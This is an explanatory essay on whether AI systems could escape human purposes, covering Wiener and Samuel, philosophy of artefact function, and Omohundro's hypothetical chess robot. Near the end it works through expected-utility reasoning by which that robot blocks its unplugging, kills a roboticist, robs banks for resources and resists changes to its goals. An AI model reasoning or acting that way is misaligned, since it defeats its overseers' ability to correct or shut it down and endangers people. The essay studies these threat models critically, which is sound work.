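# Whether an AI System Could Break Free of Human Purposes

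## The dispute and its terms

Philosophers of technology and researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm) disagree about whether an AI system could break free of human purposes. Some critics think the question is confused. Their argument, called the incoherence argument here, is that machines by definition serve the human purposes they were made for, so a machine with purposes of its own would be a contradiction. Their opponents hold the unintended-goals view, that a capable system can pursue goals its makers did not intend, whatever they made it for. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the word "purpose" differently.

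### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Both positions were in print by 1960. That May, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) in *Science*. In it he attacked the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Many people inferred from this belief that humans can always intervene in a machine's operation. Wiener disagreed, partly because machines are fast. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, and by then criticism is useless. Wiener imagined a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

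Wiener's other worry was learning, and his example was real: IBM's checkers programs. The simplest kind of game program scores each legal move by adding up a few factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program reviews the record between games and looks for the weights that best fit won games as opposed to lost ones. Suppose a move gains two pieces and loses three units of mobility. With weights of 1 for pieces and 0.5 for mobility, the move scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the program may well play it. If the program raises the mobility weight to 1 after reviewing the record, the same move scores −1 and the program avoids it, though no programmer has changed the rule. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, and he concluded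 that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

Later writers remember the warning in which Wiener combined the two worries. If people cannot step in once a fast machine has started, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In his grimmest example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules even though the country does not survive. Wiener also doubted that a slave or a machine could be both completely obedient and completely intelligent. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the modern concern with aligning AI systems to human preferences back to this essay, among others, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still cites it.

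Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote the checkers program. It learned from its wins and losses, including games against itself, and according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* it began beating Samuel quite early on. Samuel therefore knew firsthand what Wiener was describing, but he was unimpressed. His reply appeared in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. Ada Lovelace had expressed the same idea in 1843, and Alan Turing had disputed it in 1950. Samuel added that anyone who denies it must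 believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. When Wiener wrote of "the purpose put into the machine", he took for granted that people put it there, and the bottle factory in his example could ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel's denial that machines have wills therefore does not answer Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes.

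They did disagree about learning. Samuel held that a re-weighted strategy still belonged indirectly to the programmer, who wrote the rule for re-weighting. Wiener thought that this kind of programming takes away the designer's effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. A machine working correctly might then follow a person's rules to an aim that the person neither foresaw nor would accept. Samuel would have to say that the aim is still that person's, which is much harder to accept than his remarks about magic suggest.

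Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting later on an older and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of the "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in Wiener's 1960 essay. He quoted with approval Wiener's earlier judgement that the danger from computers is human stupidity in material form, not "an independent will".

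Samuel allowed one apparent exception. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Gilbert Burck, *Fortune*, 1964) reports that he granted people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. He considered a reasonable copy about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. He thought any progress would come from better understanding, and that people's control would grow with it. Burck added that several researchers were already building machines whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. One was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers.

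### Training, and what an AI agent is

Today's AI systems are more like the Perceptron than a program written rule by rule. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes early AI as based on symbolic reasoning and explicit rules, and dates the rise of deep neural networks to the 2010s, when researchers had better network designs, more computing power and far more data.

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its weights. A large model has billions of them. Programmers write the code for the calculation, and they choose the data and a score, but they do not choose the weights, which typically start out random. A learning procedure runs the network on some examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction. In symbols, it replaces each weight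 w with

w + η · ∂S/∂w

where S is the score, ∂S/∂w is the rate at which the score changes as w changes, and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this a very large number of times. The score S is the training objective. (Engineers usually state it as an error to reduce, which only flips the sign.)

This resembles the re-weighting in Samuel's checkers program, but that program weighed factors that a person could name, like mobility. In a large network, the learning procedure forms most of the factors as well as their weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the factors are. A critic in The American Scholar describes the computer as preserving our thoughts "in executable form". That description fits a payroll program better than a trained network, since nobody ever had the thoughts that the network's weights are supposed to preserve.

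A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained with the objective of predicting the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to score well on other measures, such as ratings from people or success at set tasks. In each case, the training process uses the objective to adjust the model's weights. The finished system does not refer to the objective as an instruction, and a high score does not by itself show what the system has learned to do.

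An AI agent is a system that takes a task, chooses its own steps and acts on something outside itself, such as files, websites or a robot arm. Typically, software passes the task to a language model, carries out the next step the model produces, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or someone stops it. In their paper *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use two simple programs to explain how agents differ from ordinary software. Both run without human help. One prints the first hundred prime numbers, following steps that were fixed when the programmer wrote the code. The other buys shares in the best company available, and what it does depends on data that arrive while it is running. Operational autonomy means working without human intervention while running, and it comes in degrees. A trading program that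 asks its user to break ties has less of it than one that doesn't.

### The incoherence argument

Samuel's claims were about computers, and a sufficiently strange computer might have refuted them. The incoherence argument is more ambitious because it rests on what a machine is. In numbered form:

1. The purposes that a machine serves make it the machine it is.
2. Those purposes come from people.
3. A machine that broke free of human purposes would act on purposes of its own.
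4. So a machine that broke free would lack what makes it a machine, and the idea contradicts itself.

Premise 1 depends on how far the purpose for which people make a thing settles what it is and does. Premise 2 depends on whether every goal in a machine comes from a person. Training makes that hard to judge, because developers choose the objective and the data but not what the network learns from them. Premise 3 depends on what it takes to act on purposes of one's own. Steering toward an outcome that nobody chose might be enough, or the system might have to govern itself by setting or endorsing its own ends. Judging this premise also requires some way to tell, from outside, whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. Even if the conclusion follows, a highly capable AI system might no longer be a machine in the required sense, that is, a tool in somebody's hands.

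The contradiction also changes with the definition of "machine". *Can Machines Think?* quotes a dictionary that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". On that definition a machine with a will is impossible, but a machine without one could still bankrupt its owner. *Minds, Machines and Gödel* describes a machine as something whose behaviour is completely determined by its construction and inputs, with "no possibility of its acting on its own". This excludes spontaneity but not behaviour that nobody wanted, because a fully determined course of events can still be a disaster. The narrator of Ambrose Bierce's story *Moxon's Master*, published by Standard Ebooks, defines a machine as "something that man has made and controls". "When it does not control him," Moxon answers. If control is part of the definition, a device that slips out of control is no longer a machine,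 but reclassifying it does not make the people near it any safer.

Among recent writers, Johnson and Verdicchio come closest to premise 1. They write that AI "always performs tasks that serve human purposes", and for that reason they count the people and institutions around a program as part of the AI system. But they do not draw the conclusion. In *AI Anxiety*, they write that AI without adequate bounds can go out of human control, and they call AI that escapes control or acts against human interests "already quite real for certain systems of today". They want the public to worry about the people who make the decisions. So one can insist that AI exists to serve human purposes and still expect some of it to escape human control.

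### Three senses of "purpose"

Suppose a company sells a chess program for teaching beginners. Teaching beginners is the program's function, meaning what it is for because of its design, use or history. A thing can keep its function even when it fails to perform it, as a broken clock is still for telling the time. The program also has a goal, which is an outcome it steers toward, adjusting its behaviour as circumstances change. Its goal is checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. The programmer has the intention of helping people learn chess. An intention is a purpose that someone understands, holds in mind and acts on.

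The program's goal, its function and the programmer's intention can easily differ. If the program beats every beginner in twelve moves, it achieves its goal very well, but it performs its function badly and fails to do what the programmer intended.

The example does not require the program to have a mind. The idea that machines can have goals without minds comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, which Wiener founded. According to Communications of the ACM, the name referred to the ability of both to steer themselves toward a goal. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Sungook Hong (2004) gives the standard example of a torpedo following its target. Cyberneticians saw no essential difference between its movements and a person's intentional ones, since feedback explains both. This view goes too far if it means that the torpedo understands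 what it is doing. Johnson and Verdicchio object that "goal" or "drive", applied to a robot, does not mean what it means in a human being, and that people who forget this start to imagine a machine with interests and a free will. Their objection works against anyone who infers "the program wants to win" from "the program steers toward mate", but it does not show that the program isn't really steering.

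The distinction raises a problem for the incoherence argument. Premise 1 is most plausible when "purpose" means function, since it is hard to say what a corkscrew is without saying what it is for. Premise 3 is about goals or intentions. If "purpose" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. The teaching program, for example, already has a goal that differs from its function, and it is still a chess program. A defender can reply that this counts as a goal only because people treat the moves as chess and checkmate as winning. Philosophers use the term "derived intentionality" for a meaning or aim that a thing has only because people give it. The reply is serious, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on premise 2.

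### Four senses of "break free"

"Break free" is just as loose. In the weakest sense, a system breaks free when it does what nobody intended. A chess program whose training objective rewards captured pieces might drag out won games to capture more. Wiener saw something milder in the checkers programs, which played the endgame clumsily because they kept weighing pieces as before, though position mattered more once the board was nearly empty. Much of the safety literature centres on failures like these. *TASRA* sorts five of its six types of risk by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

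In a stronger sense, breaking free means persisting against correction: the system keeps pursuing an outcome while people try to stop or change it, and it works around their attempts. The broom in Wiener's retelling of the sorcerer's apprentice does not meet this definition, since it carries on only because the boy does not know the charm that would stop it. A chess robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro does meet it. The robot kills the person who tries to unplug it, because nothing in its scoring of outcomes counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio, who discuss the scenario, ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. That is the right question about blame and about how the robot came to have arms and sensors fit for killing, but it does not address whether being unplugged would get in the way of winning at chess.

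A system could also break free by setting ends of its own. To do so, the chess program would have to give up chess for something else because it had come to endorse the new end. Samuel ruled this out when he denied that machines have a will. The incoherence argument applies most naturally here, where "purposes of its own" has its full meaning. Someone could accept that argument and still fear most of what Wiener feared. The microbiologist René Dubos, whom Hong quotes, said that technology in general cannot "theoretically" escape human control, but that in practice it was already on "an essentially independent course".

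Last, a system might keep running with no human user. Suppose the company closes and the customers leave, but the chess program keeps playing against itself on a server that nobody has switched off. It has no new goals and resists no one, but it no longer serves anybody. This is easy to imagine for a single program, at least while the server has power. Johnson and Verdicchio find it absurd on a larger scale, because people have to maintain the physical and social infrastructure in which AI operates. They compare it to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading although no companies stand behind the shares and no humans want to make money.

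## Machines as things made for a purpose

A stock exchange with no companies and no investors sounds absurd because everybody knows what a stock exchange is for. Premise 1 of the incoherence argument is the more general claim that the purposes any machine serves make it the machine it is. Philosophers have defended versions of this premise for centuries, though many were writing about living things and used machines as a contrast.

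### Watches and trees

The best-known version is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant wanted to know what it would take for a thing to have a purpose in itself, without anyone having given it one. He starts with the opposite case, in which any purpose the thing has comes from a mind outside it. A man in what looks like an uninhabited country finds a regular hexagon in the sand. He concludes that somebody drew it, because wind, sea or animals would be very unlikely to produce such a figure.

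A watch is like the hexagon but more complicated. Each wheel is there to move the others, and all of them are there for the sake of the whole. But no wheel makes another wheel, and a watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches. Its parts are arranged as they are because a watchmaker had an idea of the whole and built them to fit.

Kant's contrasting example is a tree, which he thinks produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees of its species. It grows by turning outside material into its own kind of substance. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree makes its leaves but also depends on them, and stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. In Kant's terms, a machine has only "moving power", while an organism also has "formative power", because it organises its own material. Later philosophers call the watch's purpose extrinsic, because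 the watch serves someone or something outside it, and the tree's purpose intrinsic, because the tree's activity serves to maintain the tree.

Kant was more cautious than many people who use his example, and did not claim to know that trees really have purposes. He called the idea of a natural purpose "regulative", meaning that it guides the study of organisms but doesn't explain what ultimately produces them. He allowed that a higher mind than ours might explain the whole tree mechanically, although he thought no human being would ever explain even a blade of grass that way. So Kant offers little support for a hard boundary in nature between machines and things with purposes of their own. His point about the watch, that its parts are arranged as they are because somebody wanted a watch, is much safer.

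In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1968) argues that a machine works under two kinds of control. Its materials and driving force obey the laws of physics and chemistry. Its design, meaning the shapes and arrangement of its parts, restricts how those laws operate in the machine so that it serves a human purpose. Polanyi compares this to chess, where the rules permit many moves and the player's strategy selects among them. The laws of physics likewise permit steel to take many shapes, but they don't determine that it will become a sewing machine. A complete physical description of a machine would therefore mean nothing to us until we guessed what the machine was for.

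This supports premise 1 well, at least as a claim about how we recognise machines and why they exist. But Polanyi also remarks that the harness "is not unbreakable". When a machine breaks down, the forces that drove it continue without the restriction its design had put on them. If a boiler bursts, the steam obeys the same laws as before. The maker's purpose explains why the boiler has its shape, but it has no further effect on the shape or the steam, which determine what happens next.

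### Whose interests a machine serves

Polanyi classed organisms with machines because organs serve an organism's life much as machines serve their users. The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson thinks this is a serious mistake. In *Organisms* (2013), he says that both work towards ends, but a machine works towards the ends of its maker or user, whereas an organism acts on its own behalf. In an example he borrows from Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner keeps the air conditioner running, which is good for the person who bought it. The elephant's parts therefore have functions but the elephant as a whole does not, whereas the air conditioner has a function both as a whole and in its parts.

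Cyberneticists objected that thermostats and homing torpedoes regulate and steer themselves. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and it influenced French debates about digestion. After his death, investigators found that the excrement had nothing to do with the grain, because Vaucanson had loaded it into the tail beforehand. Nicholson thinks the torpedo likewise only simulates purpose. An organism's activity has to keep it in existence, because it falls apart once that activity stops, whereas a torpedo lasts just as well switched off and gains nothing from its steering. Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, explicitly counts computers among the machines that outsiders organise and assemble.

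If he is right about all this, the torpedo has no interests, but it may still not go where the navy wants. If it turns round and locks on to the submarine that fired it, it serves neither its own interests nor its user's. Nicholson told Jain (2016), in *Organisms or Machines?*, that users can get a machine to do anything they want without worrying about whether this goes against the machine's interests. He is right that they needn't worry about its interests, but they have plenty of other reasons to worry about what it will do.

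Nicholson accepts that a system that engineers built from scratch would act on its own behalf if it produced, maintained and repaired itself, and he told Jain that he would call it alive. He also says that bacteria engineered to make biofuel still work primarily for themselves. They serve a human purpose, but they also make everything they need for their own metabolism. So a thing can serve human purposes and also have its own. To derive a contradiction from premise 1, a defender has to add that a machine has *only* extrinsic purposes. Nicholson believes this of the machines people have built so far, because they do not make and maintain themselves, but whether acting for oneself requires self-maintenance is a separate question.

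Some biologists reject the line between living things and machines. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, argue that it relies on an outdated idea of machines. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, suggests that the right description depends on the task, so an orthopaedic surgeon should think of a patient's body as a machine but a psychotherapist should not. If "machine" describes one useful way of treating a thing, then calling something a machine tells us little about what it cannot do.

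### An old landmine and three theories of function

Philosophers call things that people make for a purpose artefacts, and they disagree about what gives an artefact its function. Suppose an army buried a landmine beside a road forty years ago to stop enemy infantry. The war ended, the army disbanded and nobody removed the mine. It still works, and one morning a farmer steps on it. What the mine was for that morning depends on what gives an artefact its function.

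The simplest theory is that a thing is for whatever its maker intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives Karen Neander's version, in which a thing has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose, even if it has never had that effect. Users can confer functions too, so a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe makes the heel a hammer for the moment.

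On this theory, the mine is for injuring enemy soldiers, because its designer intended that, or perhaps for closing this road, because the soldiers who laid it intended that. Neander's formula covers how a function begins but leaves unclear how it ends. If an old intention is enough, the mine is still for stopping an army that no longer exists. If somebody must have the intention now, it has no function, since nobody wants it there. The theory also has trouble explaining why hammering is the function of a hammer but only a possible use of a shoe, since somebody intends the hammering in both cases. Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, considers the whole approach fatally flawed.

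Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain an object's function through its use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their account, a designer first works out a use plan, a way for people to get some result with the object. The designer must have grounds for thinking the plan will work, based on what the object can physically do. Designers then pass the plan on to users, who pass it on to one another. The object's function is the capacity that the plan relies on. They call this the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution, where "evolution" means the passing on of the plan.

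A plausible use plan for a mine is to arm it, bury it where the enemy will walk, record its position, keep your own side away and dig it up after the war. The plan does not include blowing up a farmer forty years later. While soldiers are carrying out the plan, the mine is for closing the road. After everyone has abandoned the plan, the mine can still explode, but nobody is using that capacity. If armies elsewhere teach recruits to use this model of mine, one could say that the model still has a function, but that would be a fact about the model rather than this particular mine.

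Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, deny that functions can be the basis of an account of what artefacts are. They would instead characterise artefacts as objects embedded in use plans. This is awkward for premise 1, since two leading theorists of artefact function do not think function makes an artefact the thing it is. A defender could restate the premise in terms of plans, which are just as human as purposes. However, the restated premise would have the same trouble with the mine, because the mine has outlasted the plan.

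In Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing has a function if earlier things of its kind had some effect and were copied because of it. The copying is done by natural selection in biology and mostly by people in the case of artefacts. Manufacturers go on making can openers because earlier ones opened cans, so even a can opener that is too blunt to open cans is for opening them. Millikan calls this a direct proper function. A new invention has no earlier things of its kind, so she adds derived proper functions. Her example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been before. The new colour is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing camouflage. Likewise, an inventor's intention has the function of bringing about whatever the inventor intends, and the new device gets its function from that.

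On Millikan's theory, the mine still has its function, because earlier mines of the same design exploded underfoot and armies ordered more of them for that reason. No change in what anybody wants can alter this history. But the history leaves unclear how to describe the function, since armies ordered mines both because they explode when someone steps on them and because they injure enemy soldiers. The mine that injured the farmer performed its function if that function is to explode when stepped on, but failed if it is to injure enemy soldiers.

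The theories give different answers about what the mine was for, but each answer is consistent with the mine exploding. Whether it explodes depends on the fuse, the state of the explosive and the weight of the farmer's foot. Knowing a thing's function can be useful evidence, as when someone clearing mines knows that soldiers lay them along roads. But this is evidence about how people built and placed the thing, and it becomes unreliable where they made a mistake or circumstances changed.

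### Being for something and doing it

Lynne Rudder Baker argues in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) that a clock is a clock because its function is to tell the time, no matter what it is made of, and that it could not lose this function and continue to exist. This is about as strong a version of premise 1 as anyone has given. But Baker also holds that there is no function without the possibility of malfunction, with examples ranging from umbrellas that blow inside out to guns that jam in combat. The maker of a key may choose too soft a metal, or the builders of a library may put too much sand in the mortar. Malfunction can also result from bad design, as when the petrol tanks of Ford Pintos exploded on impact, or from damage, as when something punctured the surface of the space shuttle Columbia during take-off.

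A function, then, is a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Premise 1 could therefore mean that every machine is *supposed* to serve some human purpose, or that every machine *does* serve one. The incoherence argument works only with the second meaning, because only then would a machine that stopped serving people be a contradiction in terms. But the theories of function support only the first meaning, and the second is false, because a jammed gun is still a gun even though it can't do what it is for.

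A thing's behaviour can depart from its function without the thing malfunctioning, as Baker's own definition shows. A failure counts as a malfunction only if the function is physically possible and the failure happens when a competent operator tries to use the thing for its function, in conditions for which people designed it. This excludes the failures of a car with an empty tank, a computer with a two-year-old at the keyboard, and a perpetual motion machine, whose function is impossible. When the farmer steps on the mine, no operator is trying to do anything with it, so the explosion is neither a malfunction nor a use of the mine.

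People also use things for purposes their makers never had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plates, which are for food but work equally well under potted plants or, stacked, for pressing water out of tofu. It describes such uses as ubiquitous among artefacts. They are possible because an object can do far more than serve its function. A machine's function consists of the one or two effects that matter to people, and its other effects happen anyway.

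Some of those other effects are harmful. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish dysfunction, where a thing does not or cannot do its job, from misfunction, where it can do its job but also produces effects that nobody wanted. They then argue, surprisingly, that software cannot dysfunction. One of their examples is a short program for computing factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The program gets this by returning 1 for an input of 0 and otherwise multiplying the input n by the factorial of n − 1. In symbols:

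f(0) = 1, and f(n) = n × f(n − 1) for n > 0.

They note that a programmer might write a sum instead of a product. The program would then compute f(n) = n + f(n − 1), which gives f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4, f(3) = 7 and f(4) = 11. These answers are wrong even though every step of the calculation is right. As Floridi and colleagues would put it, the program correctly carries out a design that nobody intended, and the error is the designer's.

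*Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025) disputes this on practical grounds. It argues that software has become too complex for engineers to find every fault, and that so many people and processes are involved in writing and running it that its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. This seems closer to how real software behaves. The dispute hardly matters for premise 1, though, because somebody wanted 24 and got 11 whether we blame the program or the programmer.

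### Nothing inside to hold it back

So far the problem with premise 1 is that it proves too little. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses it to argue against the people who rely on it. Fourie agrees with them that an artefact's purpose comes from outside it. Aristotle taught that natural things have a principle of change within themselves, so an oak grows, feeds and reproduces because it is an oak. A bed has no such principle. It burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart somebody has to put it back together. Fourie regards AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment.

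If an artefact has no inner principle, then no such principle confines it to its intended function. A horse cannot become a cow, because its form governs how it develops, but nothing comparable governs an artefact. People can put it to new uses, and it can fail to do what its maker intended while operating exactly as its actual structure dictates. Critics stress that machines get their purposes from outside, and this is a reason to expect that machines will sometimes depart from those purposes.

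Fourie also explains how such departures could follow a pattern, using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be the case if some end is to be achieved. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead, and its operators then run it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task even though no designer asked for it. AI researchers would call this an instrumental subgoal, something sought because it helps to reach another goal. "This is not a malfunction," Fourie writes. People also impose different ends at different layers of a large AI system, from the hardware and the trained model to the service and the institution that runs it, and those ends may conflict. Other departures will be coincidences, as when Aristotle's man goes to the market for vegetables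 and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that developers cannot eliminate such behaviour by debugging and will have to manage it, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans.

I-beams and beds also show where this argument is weak. An artefact can have nothing inside it that holds it to its function and still have no tendency to leave that function, as with beds that have stayed beds for centuries. Hypothetical necessity does not supply the tendency by itself, because an end can require some means without anything acting to obtain them. A bed needs a level floor, for example, but a carpenter has to level it. To obtain the means itself, a system must be able to find and take them, and Fourie has to assume that training produces such systems. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim about training, which Aristotle's philosophy cannot settle.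 The Aristotelian part of the argument does establish that an artefact's nature gives no guarantee against such behaviour.

### Broken or free

Critics can reasonably reply that a machine that departs from its function is broken, not free. Nobody thinks a car has freed itself when its brakes fail. On Nicholson's theory, an organism operates by its own norms and ceases to exist if it stops following them, while the norms for a machine are ours. When a machine does something unexpected, we call it defective by our standard, and it has no standard of its own that it might be following instead.

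This point is correct but limited. A machine's doing what nobody wanted does not show that it wanted something else. The point also keeps attention on the people who set the standard and built a machine that did not meet it. If breaking free means acting for the sake of one's own interests, a machine does not break free merely by failing to perform its function.

The word "broken" covers two different conditions. A machine may have lost an ability, like the jammed gun, or it may do the wrong thing with its abilities intact, like the factorial program with the misplaced sum, which produces wrong answers as fast as the correct program would produce right ones. The old landmine isn't broken by Baker's definition, though the farmer would be safer if it were. When people hear that a machine is broken, they tend to think of the first condition and expect the machine to stop or get worse at what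 it does, but the chess program that drags out won games to capture more pieces is not getting worse at chess.

Critics who would call an AI system "broken" rather than "out of control" may still agree with their opponents that a capable system might go on competently producing an outcome nobody chose. If so, the two sides disagree only about what to call it. If the critics mean that such a system would soon stop working, or that people could always repair it in time, then the two sides disagree about what would happen, and the critics need evidence about how these systems behave, which a definition of "machine" can't provide.

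A more ambitious critic could say that the machine has ceased to exist. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) offers a theory that could support this. Ferrario sorts AI systems into kinds by the technical capability people designed them to have, such as predicting credit risk. Two systems of a kind are the same system if they perform the same technical function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. The theory is meant to allow for change, since developers often retrain these systems. But a credit-scoring system that drifted far enough from its function would presumably no longer be the same system.

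Baker holds that when the space shuttle Columbia broke up over the United States in 2003, an object went out of existence. Other metaphysicians think there had only ever been particles, which changed their arrangement. The disagreement about what exists is genuine, but it does not affect where the debris fell.

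## Whether every goal in a machine comes from a person

Premise 2 of the incoherence argument is that the purposes a machine serves come from people. Nobody doubts this about a simple tool like a corkscrew, but it is harder to judge for machines that learn or make plans. The dispute about those machines began before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

### Lovelace and Turing

In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. In her notes on the design, Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating its powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, a person had to supply the method, even if the answers were new to everyone. The engine could solve a formula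 nobody had worked out before, provided somebody knew which operations to go through. She even imagined inventing arbitrary laws for a series and running them to see what numbers came out, though she thought this would be mostly a philosophical amusement.

Turing (1950) replied that the machines Lovelace knew about gave her no reason to expect originality, but that this did not show no machine could have it. He also considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated in a hurry, though he didn't expect this reply to silence his critics. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Turing was right that this assumption is false, but pointing to surprise is a weak reply to Lovelace, who knew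 that the engine would produce numbers nobody had foreseen.

Turing's remarks about learning count more strongly against the idea that every goal in a machine comes from a person. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. Turing pointed out that the amount a pupil can learn from these signals cannot exceed their number, so twenty of them can single out at most one pattern of behaviour from 2²⁰, or about a million. Whatever the signals leave open must depend on other things, such as how the machine works, its other experience or chance. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

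Turing also anticipated the argument that Samuel made ten years later, that a learned strategy still belongs to the programmer who wrote the rule for learning it. He agreed that a learning machine has some rules that never change, but said the rules that change during learning are more modest and valid only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The parallel is good because the men who drafted the Constitution wrote the procedure for amending it, yet most of them would probably have opposed the amendment adopted under that procedure in 1920, which gave women the vote.

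### Tracing a goal back to a designer

Johnson and Verdicchio give the most careful modern defence of premise 2. If a chess robot has a goal, either a programmer or another machine gave it that goal. If another machine did, a person or a further machine designed that one, and so on. Since machines have not always existed, the chain has to end with a person. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the drive behind an artefact's operation always goes back to "the choice of a human designer".

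They also claim that a robot cannot pull a trigger unless its software contains an instruction to do so, connected to a mechanical part that can carry it out. A programmer may have written the instruction, or the robot may have acquired it through machine learning. Without such an instruction, the robot would be producing an act from nothing, which they call "nothing short of magic". Samuel had made much the same accusation in 1960.

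This helps correct careless claims about unpredictable machines. If Johnson and Verdicchio's trading program broke ties with a half-mirror and two light sensors, it would buy shares in one company or the other depending on which sensor detected a photon. No one could predict which, but the program would certainly buy one of the two. Similarly, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may not know where it will go next but can be confident that it won't climb the walls.

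The tracing argument shows that the chain ends with a person, but not that this person chose the machine's goal. A rumour also starts with one speaker, who may have said something quite different. To show that people choose every goal a machine has, Johnson and Verdicchio would need to argue that each step in the chain passes the goal on unchanged, and they don't. They are mainly interested in who is responsible for what a machine does, and a person can be responsible for a result he or she never chose.

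### The chess robot that resists unplugging

Much of their argument is aimed at Omohundro's chess robot. Omohundro (2008) asked whether any harm could come from building one, and answered that it would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sets out the reasoning. The robot has a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and this one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

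EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where U(o) is the score of an outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, but there is a 90% chance that a roboticist will unplug it first. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 wins. Suppose it could instead block the socket, which would leave it time to win only 950 games but reduce the chance of unplugging to 10%. It could then expect 0.9 × 950 = 855 wins, so it blocks the socket. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist may give it an even higher expected number of wins.

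By the same reasoning, the robot would try to get money for chess books and tutors, by robbing banks if necessary. It would also resist anyone who tried to add checkers to its utility function, because the change would make it play less chess. A designer could prevent the killing by making the function subtract 10,000 points for harming a person. Omohundro recommends building in cooperative goals of this general kind.

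Johnson and Verdicchio, writing in 2017, find the story misleading. A robot built to play chess would make moves on a chessboard. To do anything to a roboticist, it would need sensors that detect human bodies and mechanical parts that act on them, and somebody would have to install these and write software to control them. In any robot of their time, what Omohundro calls self-protection would have consisted of instructions from people. They also thought that Omohundro's robot would require a radically different kind of computation from any that existed, and that nobody knew whether this was possible.

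*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, puts a related objection more sharply. It argues that an algorithm explores a search space, the set of possibilities its designers have defined. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess. In this view, the program's goal has no meaning outside the game, so it is "impossible by definition" for the program to pursue that goal by seizing computers or attacking people. The author thinks the same is true of programs that use neural networks.

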